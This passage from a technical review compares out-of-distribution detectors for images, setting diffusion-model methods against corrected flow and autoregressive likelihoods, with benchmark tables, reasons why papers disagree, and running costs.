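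Simple mistakes can have larger effects than any of these choices. The experimenters once read cDDPM's maps with the axes in the wrong order, which cut its voxel-level AUROC from 0.873 to 0.583, and the results table still looked plausible.

The failure on small lesions was much more consistent than the ranking. "Small" means less than 17.4 cm³, the volume of a ball about 3.2 cm across. Many of these lesions are probably secondary pieces of a tumour, since nearly every patient also had a large lesion. REFLECT, UCCD and cDDPM missed largely the same lesions, so combining the three methods would recover few. Most of the missed lesions scored higher than typical healthy tissue in the same brain, but not by enough to pass the threshold.

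### Checking a whole scan before using it

Diffusion models can also serve as a check on other medical software without having to locate anything. The three-dimensional version of DDPM-OOD does this for head CT.

A check of the scan alone may flag harmless oddities and miss ones that confuse the software. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, therefore include the software's answer. They train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and correct outputs. For a new input x and a prediction y, they compute the joint likelihood with the probability-flow ODE:

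log p(x, y) = log p(x) + log p(y | x)

The first term is low for unusual inputs, and the second is low for answers that don't suit the input. The detector flags a case when the joint log-likelihood falls more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median for a small sample of training pairs.

Raonić and colleagues report that this likelihood closely tracks the size of the prediction error in several scientific tasks, including outlining brain tumours. But the rule flags only low values. Since p(x) is one of the two terms, an unusually plain scan could still get a high score, as images of house numbers do under a model of photographs.

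## Comparison with corrected flows and autoregressive models

Before anyone used diffusion models as detectors, researchers had found several ways to correct the likelihoods of flows and autoregressive models. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the best of these corrections reach about the same AUROC as the best diffusion detectors. Any advantage of diffusion would therefore have to appear on other data, and the best evidence would come from studies in which one team ran both kinds of detector. There are few such studies, and their rankings differ.

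### Seven corrections

Three of the corrections compare the trained model with a more generic model of images:

S(x) = log p(x) − log p_generic(x)

A low S marks an image as unfamiliar. The corrections differ in their choice of generic model:

- For the likelihood ratio, Jie Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second model on familiar images with randomly altered pixels, so that it learns background statistics but little of the content.
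- For the complexity correction, Serrà and colleagues use a lossless compressor such as PNG.
- For the local autoregressive ratio, Mingtian Zhang and colleagues (2021) use an autoregressive model that has learned only local features, such as how a pixel depends on its neighbours. What remains is the evidence from the image's larger structure.

Hyunsun Choi, Eric Jang and Alexander Alemi (2018) suspected that high likelihoods for unfamiliar images are errors that vary from one trained model to the next. They therefore train an ensemble and subtract the disagreement between its members. The score is called WAIC, after the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

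WAIC(x) = mean of log p_n(x) − variance of log p_n(x)

Both the mean and the variance run over the models n, and a low value counts as unfamiliar.

The two-sided typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) flags log-likelihoods far from the usual value for familiar images. Density of states, by Warren Morningstar and colleagues (2021), extends this test to several numbers at once. For a flow, the numbers are the log-likelihood and its two terms:

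T(x) = ( log p(x), log p_z(f(x)), log |det ∂f/∂x| )

Density of states estimation fits a density to T, a set of statistics the model computes for familiar images, and flags an image whose T is improbable. If an image's noise log-density is 500 nats lower than usual and its volume term is 500 nats higher, its total log-likelihood is ordinary. A typicality test on the total therefore misses the image, but density of states estimation can detect it when T includes the two terms separately.

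The newest correction is SPEM, by Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. It adds noise to each image before computing the flow's likelihood, and adds more noise to images that look less familiar:

x′ = x + ε, where ε is Gaussian with standard deviation (1 − λ) · α

Here λ measures how similar the image's features are to those of the closest training image, and α sets the overall strength. The features come from ResNet-152, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

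### Glow and diffusion in one study

Graham and colleagues trained Glow on the same four familiar datasets as DDPM-OOD and applied three of the corrections to it. The table gives the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the average over seven pairs of different datasets, and the average over the eight tests with flipped images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Seven dataset pairs | Eight flipped sets |
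|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.061 | 0.484 | 0.520 |
| Five Glows, WAIC | 0.060 | 0.484 | 0.519 |
| Glow, typicality | 0.886 | 0.803 | 0.502 |
| Glow, density of states | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.555 |
| Autoencoder, pixel error | 0.032 | 0.568 | 0.515 |
| DDPM-OOD, pixel error only | 0.402 | 0.805 | 0.639 |
| DDPM-OOD, pixel error and LPIPS | 0.979 | 0.945 | 0.664 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 against SVHN does not require a diffusion model. Making the likelihood test two-sided raises the score from 0.061 to 0.886, close to the 0.885 predicted by the formula a² + (1 − a)², where a is the one-sided score. Density of states scores 0.078 higher than the two-sided test, and DDPM-OOD scores only 0.015 higher than density of states.

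DDPM-OOD leads density of states by more on some other pairs. It scores 0.990 to 0.849 for CelebA against CIFAR-10, and 0.685 to 0.546 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It beats density of states on 13 of the 15 tests, and the other two are nearly ties.

Much of that lead comes from LPIPS. With pixel error alone, DDPM-OOD scores lower than density of states on the dataset pairs (0.805 to 0.903) but still higher on the flipped images (0.639 to 0.555). Flipping doesn't change an image's complexity, and the Glow statistics barely respond to it. Because DDPM-OOD detects flips better even without outside features, the diffusion model has evidently learned more about how familiar images are arranged.

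Comparison with the autoencoder is the fairest way to measure what diffusion adds to reconstruction, because both methods use pixel error. Replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model raises the average from 0.568 to 0.805 on the dataset pairs and from 0.515 to 0.639 on the flipped images. Part of this gain may come from combining a hundred standardized errors instead of using one.

On the MedNIST scans at 64 × 64 pixels, density of states scored within 0.002 of DDPM-OOD on four of the six types of image. It scored much lower than DDPM-OOD when the familiar images were chest X-rays (0.765 against 1.000) or hand X-rays (0.889 against 0.999). However, the plain autoencoder scored 0.969 and 0.895 on these two types, so doing better than the flow there doesn't require diffusion.

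### A flow that sees only noise

Kim and Yoon began with the idea that unfamiliar images get high likelihoods because their distribution has low entropy. In a preliminary experiment, they raised the entropy of the SVHN images by adding noise and left the familiar images alone. The AUROC of Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA rose to nearly 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, with pixel values between 0 and 1. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' finding that noise too faint to see removes SVHN's likelihood advantage.

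They also proved a lower bound on the average likelihood gap between familiar data P and noised unfamiliar data Q′ in d dimensions:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q′[log p_θ] ≥ (d/2) · log( e^(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ² ) − H(P) − KL(P‖p_θ)

The bound rises with the noise variance σ². In the earlier example of two Gaussians, where the unfamiliar data have variance 0.25 and the familiar data 1, it becomes positive when σ² exceeds 0.75. Above that value, the noised unfamiliar data are more spread out than the familiar data.

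In real use, the images that should get noise aren't labelled, so SPEM uses the similarity λ to set how much noise each image gets. With α = 0.4, an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets noise of strength 0.04, and one with a similarity of 0.6 gets 0.16. Kim and Yoon compared SPEM with other corrections on the same residual flow, whose layers each make a small invertible change to the input. "Several statistics" fits a Gaussian mixture to more than one number from the flow, much like density of states.

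| Score | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | CIFAR-10 against CelebA | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Average of ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 | 0.613 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.991 | 0.773 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.964 | 0.694 |
| Typicality | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.994 | 0.841 |
| Several statistics | 0.892 | 0.405 | 0.993 | 0.859 |
| SPEM | 0.992 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.983 |
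| SPEM, noise without the image | 0.994 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Similarity λ alone | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

The last two rows suggest that SPEM's success comes from λ. In the noise-only version, the flow receives random noise of strength (1 − λ) · α, with α = 0.1, instead of the image. This version still does slightly better than the full method. The flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise, so it seems to do little more than turn λ back into a score. Using λ directly as the score, without a flow, works at least as well.

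Kim and Yoon consider the raw likelihood the proper comparison for SPEM, and do not claim that SPEM beats similarity. To test whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced the similarities with random numbers that separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. With SVHN as the familiar dataset, SPEM then scored between 0.785 and 0.819, better than the random similarities but well below the flow's plain likelihood, which scores at least 0.995 on the same three pairs. Adding noise guided by a poor similarity measure thus removed most of the flow's advantage.

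### The same detector in different papers

The AUROC of a single method on CIFAR-10 against SVHN can vary widely between papers. In the table, Goodier and Campbell's figures come from earlier publications. Heng and colleagues took their WAIC, typicality and likelihood ratio figures from Morningstar and colleagues, and presumably their density-of-states figures too.

| Method | Goodier and Campbell | Graham and colleagues | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues | Kim and Yoon |
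|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | 0.979 | 0.390 | 0.944 | – |
| LMD | 0.992 | – | 0.992 | 0.821 | – |
| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.060 | 0.143 | 0.760 | – |
| Density of states | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.752 | – |
| Typicality | – | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.714 | 0.887 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.912 | – | 0.064 | – | 0.851 |
| Complexity correction | 0.950 | – | 0.950 | – | 0.794 |

These differences also change the overall ranking. The next table averages each method over the nine dataset pairs that Heng et al. and Javid et al. have in common.

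| Method | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Density of states | 0.928 | 0.726 |
| MSMA | 0.928 | – |
| DiffPath, CelebA model | 0.918 | 0.813 |
| LMD | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| Typicality | 0.832 | 0.751 |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.742 | 0.886 |
| WAIC | 0.601 | 0.729 |
| DUO | – | 0.969 |

In the first column, density of states ties with MSMA for the best score. MSMA's published average of 0.945 is higher because it includes three easier pairs with Textures. In the second column, density of states comes last. It trails DUO by 0.24 using the new measurements by Javid and colleagues, but by only 0.04 using the older figures. Javid and colleagues left out MSMA, which had the best average among the diffusion detectors in Heng and colleagues' table.

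### Where the disagreements come from

The 0.390 for DDPM-OOD probably reflects a missing LPIPS term, since it is close to the 0.402 that Graham and colleagues got with pixel error alone. On the six pairs that both groups tested, Heng and colleagues' scores differ on average by 0.05 from Graham and colleagues' pixel-error scores and by 0.20 from their full scores. Using fewer reconstructions doesn't explain the low result, because Javid and colleagues also ran the network 350 times per image and got 0.944. The missing term is still an inference from the scores, and Heng and colleagues do describe DDPM-OOD as a measure of perceptual quality.

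WAIC may depend on the units of the log-likelihood, because a change of units multiplies the mean by some factor but the variance by the square of that factor. In nats, SVHN's average advantage under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow is about 2,300. The variance term can cancel this if the models' log-likelihoods for SVHN images have a standard deviation of about 48 nats (48² ≈ 2,300) while those for CIFAR-10 images hardly vary. In bits per dimension, the advantage is 1.08, but the same spread gives a variance of only 0.0005, so the correction has almost no effect. The WAIC results of Graham and colleagues never differ from the plain likelihood by more than 0.004, as one would expect if the variance term were negligible. This is only a possible explanation, because they don't state their units and ensembles can also differ in how much their members disagree.

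The likelihood ratio's weak results may well come from the details of its second model. The ratio works only if that model captures the generic statistics of images but not their content. If its training images are randomly altered too little, it will be almost identical to the first model, and if they are altered too much, it will learn little about images. More than one paper reports weak results for the method. In Kim and Yoon's experiments, it scored 0.851 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but 0.183 for CelebA against CIFAR-10.

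Differences in how the papers shrank the CelebA photographs probably explain their largest disagreement about density of states. For CIFAR-10 against CelebA, Heng and colleagues list 0.995, while Graham and colleagues measured 0.546 and Javid and colleagues 0.456. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where neither dataset needs resizing, Heng and colleagues list 0.955 and Graham and colleagues measured 0.964. Density of states and MSMA still tie when CelebA is excluded, averaging 0.863 and 0.882 respectively on the four remaining shared pairs.

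The low Glow scores in Javid and colleagues' benchmark suggest that their flow behaved differently from the others. By the two-sided formula, a typicality score of 0.714 corresponds to a raw likelihood AUROC of about 0.17, a milder inversion than the 0.061 in Graham and colleagues' study. Javid and colleagues report no raw likelihood results for Glow that would confirm this. With 500 images from each dataset, a score near 0.75 would vary by chance by only about 0.015.

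The differences between LMD's reported scores are harder to explain. Heng and colleagues reran it from public code and matched Liu and colleagues' original 0.992, while Javid and colleagues got 0.821 with EDM networks. Changing the network doesn't always cause such a drop, since Choi and colleagues got 0.979 with a consistency model.

Tuning on unfamiliar data has a smaller effect than most of these causes. It raised EigenScore's average by 0.035 and DUO's by 0.023.

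Figures copied from other papers can hide all of these problems. Goodier and Campbell's table lists WAIC at 1.000, although Graham and colleagues, whose paper they also cite, had measured 0.060. The same table gives scores of 0.974 and 0.979 for "DDPM + SSIM", but these are Graham and colleagues' results for a detector that uses MSE and LPIPS, not SSIM.

### Equal backbones

Rouzoumka and colleagues tried to remove such differences by running several diffusion detectors on the same trained networks, or backbones. They gave every detector the same images, prepared in the same way, matched noise levels by signal-to-noise ratio, and counted the network runs for each image. The table gives averages over the same twelve dataset pairs that Heng and colleagues used for DiffPath.

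| Detector | Runs | Improved diffusion, CIFAR-10 | EDM, CIFAR-10 | Improved diffusion, CelebA | EDM, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 1 | 0.887 | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| MSMA | 10 | 0.792 | 0.796 | 0.881 | 0.790 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.778 | 0.792 | 0.829 | 0.776 |
| GEPC | 8 | 0.616 | 0.774 | 0.749 | 0.745 |
| DDPM-OOD | 364 | 0.550 | 0.559 | 0.581 | 0.575 |

The column headings name the type of network and its training data. Changing only the type of network shifts GEPC's average by 0.158 in one case and MSMA's by 0.091 in another. Two papers can therefore reach different conclusions about a detector only because they used different networks. CFS, which uses the network's internal features, leads in all four columns.

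The protocol favors CFS and DiffPath over DDPM-OOD and MSMA because it uses the same set of networks for every familiar dataset. With the CIFAR-10 networks, for example, a detector may have to treat SVHN as familiar even though the network never trained on it. MSMA averaged 0.945 in Heng and colleagues' tests, which used a separate network for each familiar dataset.

Rouzoumka and colleagues also had to rewrite the detectors to fit a common interface. Their DDPM-OOD uses pixel error without LPIPS, so its low scores are weak evidence about the original method. Their DiffPath starts from a noised image instead of a clean one and computes different path statistics. It averaged 0.829 with an improved-diffusion network trained on CelebA, while Heng and colleagues reported 0.931 for the original with a CelebA model. They left out EigenScore and SCOPED because they could not get suitable runs of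 either. EigenScore also needed much more computation, and some of its public files didn't work reliably.

Here too, a detector's performance depends on how it models familiar values. Replacing CFS's comparison of means and variances with a nearest-neighbour search raised its average from 0.886 to 0.910 on one CIFAR-10 network and from 0.916 to 0.950 on the other. The study includes no flows or autoregressive models, so it can't show whether diffusion has an advantage over them.

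### Running costs

Javid and colleagues timed six diffusion detectors on one A100 graphics card, judging a single image at a time.

| Detector | Network runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | 10,000 | 190.85 |
| EigenScore | 7,000 | 9.48 |
| DDPM-OOD | 350 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 10 | 0.29 |
| DUO | 197 | 0.28 |
| GEPC | 16 | 0.15 |

The number of runs doesn't reliably indicate how long a detector takes, because some detectors can do their runs in parallel. DUO makes about twenty times as many runs as DiffPath but takes equally long, since each of DiffPath's steps depends on the one before. Parallel runs help someone who needs a quick answer about one image, but they don't reduce the total computation, so a system that screens millions of images would still have to do all 197 runs for each one.

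DDPM-OOD's 350 runs are far fewer than the 5,050 in its full version. Graham and colleagues found that a version with 637 runs still beat density of states on 13 of 15 tests.

Extra runs don't always improve detection. In tests by Rouzoumka and colleagues on the improved-diffusion CIFAR-10 network, MSMA averaged 0.781 with two runs and 0.792 with ten. CFS used a single run.

A corrected flow takes little compute by comparison. One pass through Glow gives the likelihood and its two terms, which are all that typicality and density of states need. The complexity correction also requires compressing a file, the likelihood ratio adds a second model, and WAIC as Graham and colleagues ran it needs five trained models. SPEM needs one pass each through the flow and ResNet-152, plus a search through the features of the training images.

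### What diffusion adds

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, two-sided calibration accounts for most of the improvement over raw likelihood. In Graham and colleagues' study, it accounts for 0.825 of the 0.918 gap between Glow's likelihood and the full DDPM-OOD. Outside features can also separate the two datasets without a generative model, and a similarity score based on them reaches 0.995 in Kim and Yoon's experiments. The high scores of DDPM-OOD and LMD on this pair are therefore weak evidence for diffusion, since both methods fail there without LPIPS. DUO's score of 0.986 is better evidence because DUO uses neither a two-sided test nor outside features.

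Diffusion models help more clearly on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The likelihoods of the two datasets overlap, so a two-sided test can barely separate them, and density of states scores 0.571 in one paper and 0.504 in another. In Javid and colleagues' benchmark, EigenScore and DUO reach about 0.88 without labels or outside features, but DDPM-OOD scores 0.618 and LMD 0.601, so using a diffusion model is not enough. The gain comes from measuring how the network responds to small changes in its input.

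Older generative models also do better on this pair than the density of states result suggests. Heng and colleagues list 0.736 for Glow with the complexity correction and 0.830 for Improved CD, an energy-based model, which learns a density without computing its normalizing constant. These figures come from separate papers, so comparing them is uncertain. A nearest-neighbour search on DINOv2 features, which needs no generative model, reached 0.976 in Bhuyan's tests. Diffusion is thus most useful when a user has only unlabelled familiar images and no suitable pretrained encoder.

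None of these studies compares flows and diffusion models using the same calibration and image features. One could fit a density-of-states detector to the two terms of a diffusion model's ODE likelihood and compare it with one fitted to Glow on the same images. One could also score the autoencoder's reconstructions with LPIPS, which would show how much of DDPM-OOD's lead over the autoencoder comes from the pretrained network that LPIPS uses.
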